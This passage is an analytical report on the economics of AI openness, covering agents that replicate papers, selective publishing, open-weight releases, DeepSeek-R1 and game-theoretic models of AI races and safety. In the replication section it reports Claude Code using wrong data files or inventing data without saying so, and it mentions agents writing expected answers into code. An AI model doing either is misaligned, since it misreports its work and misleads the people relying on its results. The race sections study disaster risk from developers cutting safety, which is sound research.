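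Nagle suggests several reasons. Companies have built their work around how a particular model behaves, they trust well-known suppliers, and they may want contractual assurances that nobody offers for an open model. Many of the best open models are Chinese, which worries some buyers. Nagle estimates that customers could save about $25 billion a year by always choosing the best model for the price. The estimate may be too high because it relies on observable price and performance, and open models seem to do worse on private tests than on public ones. OpenRouter also handles only about 1% of the spending on models of this kind. Still, the pattern looks like a milder version of the trouble Bell's rivals had reaching customers.

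### When AI agents replicate papers

AI agents can now do much of the work of turning a paper into code. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce results from well-known papers in machine learning and in the use of AI for science. For each task, they removed one graph from a paper and gave the agent an hour, internet access and a seventh of an advanced chip to recreate the graph by running the experiment. If the original experiment was too big, the agent had to design a smaller one that tested the same claim.

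Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters, that directs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which writes the code. An AI judge scored the results on how well they supported the paper's claim and whether the agent had actually run the experiment. On kinds of papers that Faraday had not trained on, its average score was 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone and 6% higher than that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work when the judge had rated it higher. The improvement seems to have come from better scientific judgement, since Faraday used the same coding tool as the GPT-5.5 baseline. Faraday was less likely to take shortcuts such as writing the expected answer into the code.

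Agents may also improve on what they read. Suwannik (2026), in *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, gave Anthropic's Claude Code 11 papers from different fields and told it to reproduce a result from each and then beat that result. Claude Code reported success with all 11, each within a working day, including a program that ran 193 times faster than the original.

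Suwannik did not check the code independently, and in some runs Claude Code used the wrong data files or invented data without mentioning it. The papers were also unusually easy to work with, because nearly all had been chosen for having public code, public data and experiments that ran in about 30 seconds. Even then, the published code did not always match the paper, and one project depended on a private simulator that Claude Code had to replace with a simplified version. The results show that one person can now explore a well-documented paper very cheaply, but they provide little evidence about papers that leave out important parts.

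Cheaper replication affects both access and performance. Suppose that 1,000 new papers a month look worth testing, and that one in 100 contains something useful. A large firm spends up to $1 million a month on testing them and a small firm up to $10,000. If each test takes $20,000 of engineers' time, the large firm can test 50 papers a month and the small firm none. If agents cut the cost to $200, the large firm can test all 1,000 and the small firm 50. The large firm would then find 10 useful papers a month, up from an average of one every two months, and the small firm would find an average of one every two months.

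| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Papers tested at $20,000 each | 50 | 0 |
| Useful methods found, on average | 0.5 | 0 |
| Papers tested at $200 each | 1,000 | 50 |
| Useful methods found, on average | 10 | 0.5 |

The small firm can now learn as much from the literature as the large firm could before. The large firm still finds 20 times as many useful methods, but it has tested all 1,000 papers and has $800,000 left for its own experiments. If the cost of testing a paper fell to $10, the small firm could also test all 1,000, and neither firm would have an advantage in learning from published work.

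The large firm would keep its advantage wherever a small test is not enough. Faraday's small experiments can show that a paper's claim is plausible, but not whether the method will still work on 50,000 chips. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the most valuable methods look ordinary until someone tries them at scale. Agents reduce the need for engineers far more than the need for compute. As engineering gets cheaper, compute may become the scarcer resource, just as data and AI projects became more valuable after TensorFlow's release.

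Frontier developers may also gain from the agents. Small firms mostly rent the best agents from these developers, as Falck and colleagues did with GPT-5.5, so part of what they save on engineers goes to the developers. The developers can also use stronger models internally before releasing them. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues raised the possibility that leading developers would use capable models as automated researchers to find better methods and chips, which would increase their lead. Other firms would benefit from these discoveries only if the leaders chose to publish them.

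## Why companies publish some research and withhold the rest

A company can publish a new training method but keep its training data secret, or release a small model's weights while selling access to a larger one. Economists call it selective revealing when a firm deliberately shares some of its knowledge with everyone, including competitors, and keeps the rest. Henkel used the term in 2006 to describe companies that adapted the Linux operating system for their own devices and published part of the code. *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over* (Jee and Sohn, 2023) summarises Henkel's argument that, because finding and managing research partners is expensive, a firm may do better to publish and let interested outsiders come forward.

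Alexy, George and Salter pointed out in *Cui Bono?* (2013) that a firm can reveal either a problem or a solution. An AI developer might publish a set of tasks that its models fail, hoping others will work out how to do them, or a training method, hoping others will adopt and improve it. Either way, the firm gives up control of what it reveals to influence what other people do next.

### What a firm hopes to gain

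Recruitment is probably the best-known motive for publishing. Some scientists accept lower pay from an employer that lets them publish. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, for about a decade before ChatGPT, large technology companies attracted academics with high salaries and a promise that they could keep publishing.

A company may also want to shape what other researchers work on. If it publishes an early result on a problem it cares about, university groups may take up the problem at their own expense. Polidoro and Toh, whose work Jee and Sohn cite, argued that companies with a new technology sometimes fear substitutes more than imitators. If only one company uses a method, it may lose when everyone else settles on a different one, so it may prefer to be imitated.

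Companies can also benefit when the tools they release become standards. After Google gave away TensorFlow and Meta gave away a rival tool, PyTorch, other people built software that worked with them, and students learned to use them before applying for jobs. Firms can also profit by lowering the price of things customers use alongside their main product. A cloud company gains from free AI models because people need computers to run them. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, giving a related reason for releasing model weights: "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

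Publishing can serve two purposes, which call for different kinds of release. It can improve a firm's reputation with customers, investors and regulators, and it can protect the firm from other people's patents, because nobody can validly patent a method that is already public.

| Motive | What the firm might release | What it can still keep |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting scientists | Papers that name their authors | Code, data and weights |
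| Shaping outside research | A problem, a dataset or an early method | How it uses the results in products |
| Setting a standard | Software tools | The products it builds with them |
| Making a complement cheap | Model weights | Cloud services and customer data |
| Blocking patents | A description of the method | The settings that make it work well |

### What IBM gained from other people's work

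Outsiders who build on a firm's paper may produce something that the firm can use. Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, looked for such cases in the papers and patents of listed American companies. In one example from 1986, two IBM researchers, Müller and Bednorz, discovered a material that carries electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Sixteen of IBM's patents cited their paper, and Shvadron estimates that those patents were worth $146 million to IBM.

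Researchers outside IBM cited the same paper in 6,166 publications, and other scientists then built on those. Another 563 IBM patents, worth about $1.9 billion to the company, cited this outside work. IBM might have obtained some of these patents even if it had kept the discovery secret and someone else had made it later, so not all of the $1.9 billion is a return on publishing. But the example shows how a firm can earn much more from what others do with a paper than from the paper directly.

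The IBM case is extreme, but the indirect route is common. Companies' own patents cited only 7% of the papers the companies published up to 2000. For another 33%, the company's patents cited outside research that built on the paper, up to three steps removed. (The figures are 5.7% and 22.4% when Shvadron includes papers up to 2015, many of which are too recent to have had much effect.) The direct citations came after 3.5 years on average and the indirect ones after 8 to 13 years. Three steps is a loose connection, and some of these patents probably cite research that the inventors hardly used.

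### Testing whether follow-on research helps the publisher

A promising discovery attracts outside researchers and also leads the company to invest more, so a firm might do well after a much-cited paper without gaining anything from the citations. Shvadron separated the effect of the citations from that of the discovery's promise by using the way publishers assembled printed journals. Staff usually grouped papers into issues in order of acceptance, regardless of topic. If an issue happened to contain an article by a famous scientist, more people opened it, and some noticed the other papers.

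Shvadron measured this luck by adding up the H-indexes of the two most prominent other authors in each issue. (A researcher with an H-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The analysis covers 156,486 papers that 1,522 firms published between 1990 and 2012, and compares papers from the same journal and year. It leaves out special issues because editors choose their contents by topic. Two checks support the method. Famous authors in a randomly chosen issue did not predict how much outside research followed, and the effect was stronger before scientists began reading journals online.

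The table shows what the estimates imply if the amount of outside research building on a paper doubles.

| Chance that | On average | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's authors publish again for the firm | 51% | 59% |
| They file a patent for the firm at least five years later | 30% | 37% |
| They still publish for the firm ten years later | 25% | 33% |
| They later write a paper with university researchers | 44% | 53% |
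| The firm hires a well-known scientist in the same field | 8% | 12% |

In Shvadron's study, researchers whose papers attracted more follow-on work from outside the company were more likely to stay, although managers often worry that publishing will advertise their best researchers to other employers. Shvadron could only observe researchers who went on publishing, however. The direction of these effects is much more certain than their size. A simple comparison implies that doubling the follow-on research raises the chance of publishing again by only about half a percentage point, while the journal method gives an effect 15 times as large. Shvadron suggests the gap arose because famous neighbours brought in readers from other fields, who found unexpected uses for the work. That is possible, but such a large difference needs more evidence.

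Outside research helped firms even when they did not build on it. Much of the increase in patents came from patents that cited none of the follow-on work. Shvadron attributes this to managers, who find it hard to judge scientific quality and so treat outside interest as a sign of which people and projects to support. A former employee of Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, wrote that the company for some time linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition.

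Firms gained more when they owned something that complemented the research. When the authors had also filed a closely related patent, doubling the follow-on work raised their chance of patenting again by about 7 percentage points. Without a related patent, the increase was about 5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms also gained more in fields that few people had explored, and from research they had done themselves rather than with a university. A related patent is a narrow test of complementary assets because it doesn't measure compute, data or customers. Even so, the result is consistent with TensorFlow's release, after which investors raised the value of companies that already had AI staff.

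Shvadron studied only published papers, so the results show what a firm gains when its papers get more attention, not what it would have gained by keeping them secret. The main analysis also leaves out conference papers, which contain much of the most important AI research. A benefit that takes a decade to arrive may also be worth little to an AI company that replaces its main product every few months.

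### Who patented what followed from AI papers

Jee and Sohn studied 5,835 papers that 86 listed companies, including Microsoft, Google and IBM, published in leading AI journals and conferences between 2006 and 2016. For each paper, they collected the later papers in those journals and conferences that cited it, then counted the patent applications that cited any of these later papers.

The companies that published the original papers filed 146 of these patent applications, while everyone else filed more than 5,300, about 36 times as many. The gap isn't surprising, since Jee and Sohn compared one company with the rest of the world for each paper. But if patents are a fair guide, most of the inventions that grow out of a company's AI research belong to somebody else.

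For every ten additional papers that cited the original, the publishing company's rate of patenting rose by about 26%, compared with 7% for outsiders. The company also gained more when the later papers stayed close to the original topic. But outsiders filed far more patent applications to begin with, so if those percentages held across the whole sample, ten more citing papers would mean about 40 more applications by the publishers and almost 400 by everyone else.

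These are correlations, and a company may simply have patented more in fields that were growing. Patents are also a poor record of AI knowledge. Jee and Sohn note that companies have another advantage in AI, the data needed to do the research and make money from it. A firm with good data can let others improve its algorithms and still be best placed to use them. IBM published many AI papers in this period but did not reveal the key knowledge behind Watson, its commercial AI platform.

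### Why developers give away models

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up much more than one that publishes a paper, because customers no longer have to pay it for access. Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, studied why firms accept this loss, using 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six features: its weights, licence, training data and design, and how freely people could fine-tune and run it.

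Their model assumes that a firm keeps making its product more open until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in:

Y = φX₁ + νX₂

Y is what the firm loses by being slightly more open, for example by helping imitators. X₁ measures how many more people would build on the model now, and φ is what each of them is worth to the firm. X₂ measures how much those people would improve the firm's next model, and ν is the value of that improvement. They may find faults, publish good ways to fine-tune the model, or create data that the firm can use in training.

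Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so firms must expect most of the return later. Having 100 more outside developers was associated with a score about 0.05 higher for the owner's next model, compared with a median model score of 0.17. They found a clear immediate benefit for only one major developer, Alibaba, which charges customers to run Qwen models on its cloud.

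Openness attracted fewer additional users as models improved. Its estimated effect on adoption is proportional to 6.5 − 14.9q, where q is the model's quality score. The effect is positive for the median model but reaches zero at a score of about 0.43, and the best model in the sample scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because better models need more computing power, so fewer people can run them at home or in their offices. A developer near the frontier also has more to lose from openness, because it could charge a high price for access. The models closest to the frontier were less open on average.

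The split between present and future benefits is fragile. Jamison and Yu could not observe what openness costs a firm, so they assumed that φ was 2.5 and chose a cost that would reproduce the firms' actual decisions. They then used that cost to estimate φ, and got 0.03. Repeating the process with the new value did not produce a stable answer. Their method may also count motives such as recruitment and reputation as future value, since the equation omits them. The estimate of how much outsiders improve the next model comes from only 62 pairs of models and is only weakly significant.

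Adoption today does not easily explain why firms give models away, and that finding holds despite these problems. Some firms may be giving up revenue now in exchange for future improvements. If so, a firm that already has the staff and compute to train the next model is in the best position to use what outsiders discover.

### How compulsory openness could backfire

When firms hold back too much, a government requirement to release more can sometimes make things worse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this with a mathematical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their scenario, an established developer sells access to its AI model to a company that adapts it for some purpose, such as a writing assistant. Later, a rival developer enters the market and the company can switch.

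Openness makes an established developer's model easier for a company to adapt, which brings the developer more business now. It also makes a rival's model easier to adapt later, because the company can reuse the published tools and settings. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because the company would lose some of what it has learned about that model's strengths and faults. The developer's best strategy depends on how valuable this experience is.

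| Value of experience with the first model | Fee | Openness | What the customer does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Medium | High | Restricted | Stays |
| High | Low | Partial, but less restricted | Stays |

When experience with a model is worth little, the developer cannot afford to keep the customer, so it opens everything and charges as much as it can while the customer is there. When experience is worth a lot, the developer charges a low fee at first to get the customer used to its model and makes its money later. A law requiring full openness would ruin this second strategy by making it easy for the customer to leave.

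Suppose a developer charges a medical software company $2 per thousand requests because it expects to keep the company's business for years. A new law makes the developer publish everything that would help people adapt the model, which saves the software company the equivalent of $1 per thousand requests. But the developer now expects to lose the customer when a rival appears, so it raises its fee to $5. Even after the saving, the software company pays $2 more per thousand requests, and it uses the model less. It benefits later, when it can switch to the rival at lower cost. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if society loses more early on than it gains later.

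The trap can disappear if experience is portable. A software company that has learned how to test and instruct AI models in general would lose little by switching, so the developer had less chance of keeping it to begin with. The economic model also assumes that the established developer has no competitor until the second period. If several good AI models were available from the start, the developer in the example probably could not raise its fee from $2 to $5 without losing its customer at once. Xu and colleagues did not test their economic model on data. They also treat full openness as an extreme case, so their argument is not a prediction about the European Union's AI Act or California's law on frontier AI, which require developers to provide certain documents, some of them only to particular recipients.

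If a disclosure rule requires a developer to publish its methods, the developer can respond by changing its prices, putting its best methods into a product the rule does not cover, or doing less of the kind of research it has to reveal.

### The argument that openness entrenches large firms

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that openness alone does little to reduce the concentration of power in AI. People can inspect, reuse and build on an open model, but they still lack the computing power, data and paid labour that went into making it, and they often have to run it on a large company's cloud. Many also use software tools that Google or Meta created, which makes their work easy for those companies to adopt.

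Widder, Whittaker and West argue that a large firm that opens its models gets free improvements, a supply of trained workers and a reputation for generosity, and loses little that it needs. They also argue that companies use the loosely defined word "open" to influence regulation. Jamison and Yu's estimates lend some support to the claim about free improvements, since those estimates depend on owners learning from the people who build on their models.

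Supporters of open weights reply that closed models leave customers with even less power. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued in a public letter that open weights strengthen competition and let customers adapt models, change suppliers and keep control of what they learn. The cloud companies stood to benefit, because they sell the computing power people use to run open models. But people do use these models, and by August 2026 they had published more than 150,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to a report that Xu and colleagues cite.

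Both sides can be right because they mostly make claims about different things. A university group that fine-tunes Qwen can do research it could not do before, even if Alibaba gains more from the release than the group does. Widder, Whittaker and West have the stronger case on market power, since customers still spend most of their money on closed models even when open ones are cheaper and nearly as good. But their argument does not show that outsiders would be better off if the weights were secret, because academics would lose access to the models and Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still own their data centres.

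The critique is also weaker against firms trying to catch up. Moonshot and DeepSeek did not control the market when they began releasing models, so they had no dominant position for openness to protect. The suspicion is more reasonable for a company like Meta, which already had billions of users.

### What companies now keep to themselves

Companies became less willing to publish as AI became more profitable. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 attributed its lack of technical detail to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, because secrecy served both. By early 2024, Semafor was reporting that top AI firms had asked employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

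In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Later that year, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) described the industry as withholding key information.

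Startups publish very little in scientific journals and conferences. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and colleagues looked for papers from all 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) described the results in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (“More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper”). The team counted only papers with a company employee as first or corresponding author, which suggests that the company made a major contribution. It found 2,077 papers, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

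More than half the companies had no qualifying paper. In 2025, all the companies together produced about one in every thousand AI papers. The top 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, only 8 of about 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

Ioannidis asked how outsiders could judge whether the companies' claims are true and reproducible without peer-reviewed papers. He had raised the same concern in 2015 about Theranos, a blood-testing company whose claims turned out to be fraudulent. But counting peer-reviewed papers misses much of what AI companies release. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that many of them announce their work in blog posts and technical reports because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh thought it mattered more whether a company had released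 enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it.

The study also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have published a great deal of AI research, because they are publicly traded. Some of the startups probably sell products built on other firms' models and have no research to publish. Counting papers also does not show whether a company is hiding discoveries or has not made any. The results are better evidence that startups contribute little to the scientific literature than that they are withholding important findings.

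Nur Ahmed, a researcher at the University of Arkansas, thought the low numbers made economic sense. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company that reveals a technical advance often gets little in return. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the transformer paper a cautionary tale. Google patented parts of the design, but Abdalla said nobody paid Google for it.

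### Why some developers still publish

Chinese developers have published more than the leading American ones. DeepSeek described the design of its V3 model, gave the number of parameters, and reported that training used 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and about 2.8 million hours of chip time. OpenAI disclosed none of these figures for GPT-4. DeepSeek also released V3's weights, but not its training data.

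A company that is behind has good reasons to publish its research and release its model weights. It cannot charge as much for access as the leader can, and if it is Chinese, people outside China may not trust it with their data. If it releases the weights, they can run the model on their own computers. It also gives away less than a leader would by publishing, because the leaders may already know much of what it has found. This fits Jamison and Yu's finding that developers became less open as their models approached the frontier.

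Meta seems to have followed the same logic in the other direction. It released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced its new model Muse Spark only through its own apps and a paid interface for developers. OpenAI kept its best models closed but released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. A firm can therefore release some models and withhold others, so a single open release is not much evidence about what else it knows. If the Chinese developers reach the frontier, they may stop publishing too.

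Selective revealing affects who gains from the research that remains public. A company that reviews its papers before release will tend to withhold those that would most help its rivals. Universities and most independent researchers rarely apply that test. Frontier developers can still read everything that these groups and Chinese companies publish, while publishing less themselves. A university that publishes a new training method in 2026 may therefore help OpenAI or Google as much as it would have in 2016, but it can expect to learn less from them.

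## Publishing capability results

A capability result can give readers an existence proof (the knowledge that something can be done), a recipe (how to do it), and an artefact (the finished product, such as a set of model weights). Developers can release any of these without the others.

Evidence that a result is achievable is most useful to organisations that can start a large project at short notice. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Few university groups could move staff and compute to a new problem so quickly.

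Publishing a training method helps anyone with the skill and compute to follow it. Releasing the trained model helps many more people, since they need only the hardware to run it, but it can also help strong rivals, who can study the model and train their own on its answers.

### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, show how the three can reach the public separately. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced the model o1. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt at each problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Scores kept rising with more of this training and with more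 time spent reasoning before each answer.

Rivals now knew that the approach behind o1 worked and that more compute would improve its results, but they did not know which algorithm, data or rewards OpenAI had used. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason, so competitors could not train their own models to copy it directly.

DeepSeek released a recipe and an artefact in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described training a model called R1-Zero without any human-written examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer a reward, r, for reaching the right result in the required format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

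A = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

A positive A makes the model more likely to write similar answers, and a negative A makes it less likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, A is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

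R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, slightly above o1's, but the model mixed English and Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains how DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It fine-tuned the model again on about 800,000 samples, including the model's best answers so far, and finished with reinforcement learning on requests of all kinds.

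Following the recipe at full scale took a lot of compute. According to a revised version of the paper, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total, and each answer could be tens of thousands of tokens long. The recipe also required a strong base model, but DeepSeek had already released the weights of the one it used.

### Who used R1

DeepSeek also released several smaller models, which it made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. They outperformed the ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same models, and people could run the smallest on a home computer. DeepSeek had therefore benefited from larger firms' releases too.

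Large firms adopted R1 quickly. Microsoft added it to Azure, its cloud service, on 29 January 2025, and Amazon offered it to cloud customers the next day. Both could sell the computing power to run a model they had not paid to train. Hugging Face started a public project to recreate the training code and data, which DeepSeek had not released. R1's users ranged from hobbyists to two of the richest companies in the world, though these examples do not show how much each gained.

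Outsiders cannot tell whether the R1 paper changed how Google or Anthropic trained their models. OpenAI probably had less to learn from it, since it already had a working method. Its recipe was likely most useful to developers that had good base models and enough chips but had not yet made reasoning training work, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

It is also unclear how much o1 helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek's researchers had published the group-comparison algorithm in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1, and might have developed R1 anyway. Seeing that o1 worked may still have persuaded them to spend more on the idea, or to drop others.

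### Faster progress and closer races

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom wrote that openness spreads existing techniques faster in the short run, though he expected only a small effect because so much was already public. Over a longer period, firms may do less research if rivals can copy it, although even a brief head start can be profitable. Bostrom's best guess was that one developer's voluntary openness would speed up progress, while a rule requiring everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down.

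Bostrom's main concern was the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and more developers can work close to the frontier. The leader is then less able to put safety first. If making a system controllable takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished, a developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead cannot. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will skip the safety work.

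The best open-weight models are about four to ten months behind the frontier, so a six-month delay would use up more than half of the leader's advantage over them, and perhaps all of it. The leading closed developers are even closer to one another. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that firms are more likely to rush out unsafe products when their technologies are similar, though some wait to learn from their rivals' experience.

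A close race also has the advantage of making it harder for one small group to control advanced AI. According to Bostrom, whether openness would favour people who are already powerful depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, sharing algorithms makes compute more important, which favours governments and rich companies. If only one last idea is missing, openness helps small groups, which can add that idea to shared knowledge instead of having to discover everything themselves. The evidence on methods that work better at scale suggests that compute is currently scarcer than ideas, at least for training the largest models.

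Bostrom noted that knowledge released long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. That was a good reason to publish in 2017, but a weak one for publishing a method that rivals could use in their next model. A developer could start open and become secretive later, but if everyone expects this, its early openness gives rivals little assurance that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. Such assurance might have made them less eager to race.

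Bostrom's worry that openness shrinks the leading developer's advantage, and with it the room to work on safety, applies best when the leader publishes its own results. When a university publishes a new method, the leader's advantage may grow instead. That could give the leader more room to work on safety, though nothing would oblige it to do so.

### When knowing rivals' progress adds danger

Publishing results also shows competitors how far a developer has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this knowledge affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

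A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams do not care which of them succeeds safely, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the top two. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2. It would, because a 20% chance of success is better than losing, which it values at zero. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. With a gap of 0.6, the risk would be 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

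The table applies the model's formulas to three races. A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

| Risk of disaster when teams know | No one's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When enmity is strong, they are usually most dangerous when they know one another's capabilities. But in the last row, where enmity is weaker and capability matters less, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

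The model leaves out that publishing also makes rivals more capable. If they narrow the gap, the leader has to take more risk, as Bostrom feared.

Complete ignorance is not a realistic option for AI developers, which know a good deal about their own models and can test their rivals' products. The more relevant comparison is between the last two columns, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this with a race that involves luck. For two teams with scores kᵢ and kⱼ:

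Chance that i wins = e^(mkᵢ) ÷ (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A team that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. When teams know each other's capability, they cut safety to win if they are close and compete less if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that, unless a lead is highly decisive, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Their version seems closer to the present AI market, since AI research involves a lot of luck and several developers can profit at once. The original model would better fit a race in which the first to succeed takes everything.

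Another weakness is that the teams choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each might slow down, if the other does too, to avoid a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This mutual restraint is harder when new capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts and so is more tempted to break the arrangement.

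Developers could in principle share how capable their models are without sharing how they built them, which would let them monitor one another while giving away less. But when a capability is new, it is hard to report progress without also showing others that the capability is possible, as OpenAI's test scores for o1 did.

A narrower gap may not always be more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model, from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. If a desperate laggard is the main danger, helping it catch up could make the race safer.

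*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired 338 participants in a race game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more, but carried a growing risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when behind. These findings were exploratory, made after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. All the players could follow the race, so the game does not show whether secrecy would have made them more careful.

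### Contests with visible and hidden solutions

Contests provide better evidence on how visibility affects the speed of progress. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, from superconductors and AI benchmarks to Formula 1. New records tended to come in bursts, separated by long periods without improvement. They explain this pattern as a mixture of rare leaps to completely new solutions and small improvements to the current best one. Only people who can see the best solution can make those small improvements.

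Yin and Wang used a series of programming contests to test how much it matters that competitors can see each other's solutions. In the early contests, everyone could always see all the solutions. Later contests hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as hidden phases of the same length. Comparing phases within a single contest could be misleading because the open phase always came second, but hidden phases also did worse than the same period of fully open contests.

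Yin and Wang also studied who broke records in data-science contests where solutions stayed hidden. Their model predicts that after n attempts, the current record holder's chance of setting another record is proportional to 1 ÷ ln n, and everyone else's is proportional to 1 ÷ n. Between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt, the record holder's chance would halve, while everyone else's would fall by 99%. The data broadly matched these predictions. Record holders may also be more skilled, so access to the best solution probably does not explain the whole difference.

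These findings suggest that hiding capability results slows the field as a whole but strengthens its leader. The contests did not test this for frontier AI. A contestant who sees a better program can edit it at almost no cost, whereas a developer that reads about a better training method may need thousands of chips to try it. The findings also count how many records were set without measuring the size of each improvement, and the contestants did not risk losing business by revealing their work.

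### How many months secrecy buys

Withholding a result helps only until other people get it some other way. Bostrom named the movement of staff and interns as an important way ideas spread, and AI developers have since paid very large sums for one another's researchers. Other developers may also make the same discovery independently, or imitate a model by training on its answers (distillation). DeepSeek's small models show how well distillation can work when the original developer allows it.

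Some developers copy other developers' capabilities without permission. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic blames "distillation attacks" and evasion of chip export controls for keeping Chinese developers close behind. It says that stopping both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers and would gain from the policies, so its claim is advocacy rather than a measurement. An article in Lawfare argues instead that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, since they can copy and reverse-engineer what the leader builds.

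A developer can work out what withholding a particular result achieves by asking when each reader would learn it anyway.

| Months until the reader gets the result through | Frontier rival | Follower | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own discovery | 4 | 14 | 36 |
| Hiring someone who knows it | 6 | 16 | never |
| Imitating the model's answers | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Someone else's publication | 12 | 12 | 12 |
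| **Delay from withholding** | **4** | **8** | **12** |

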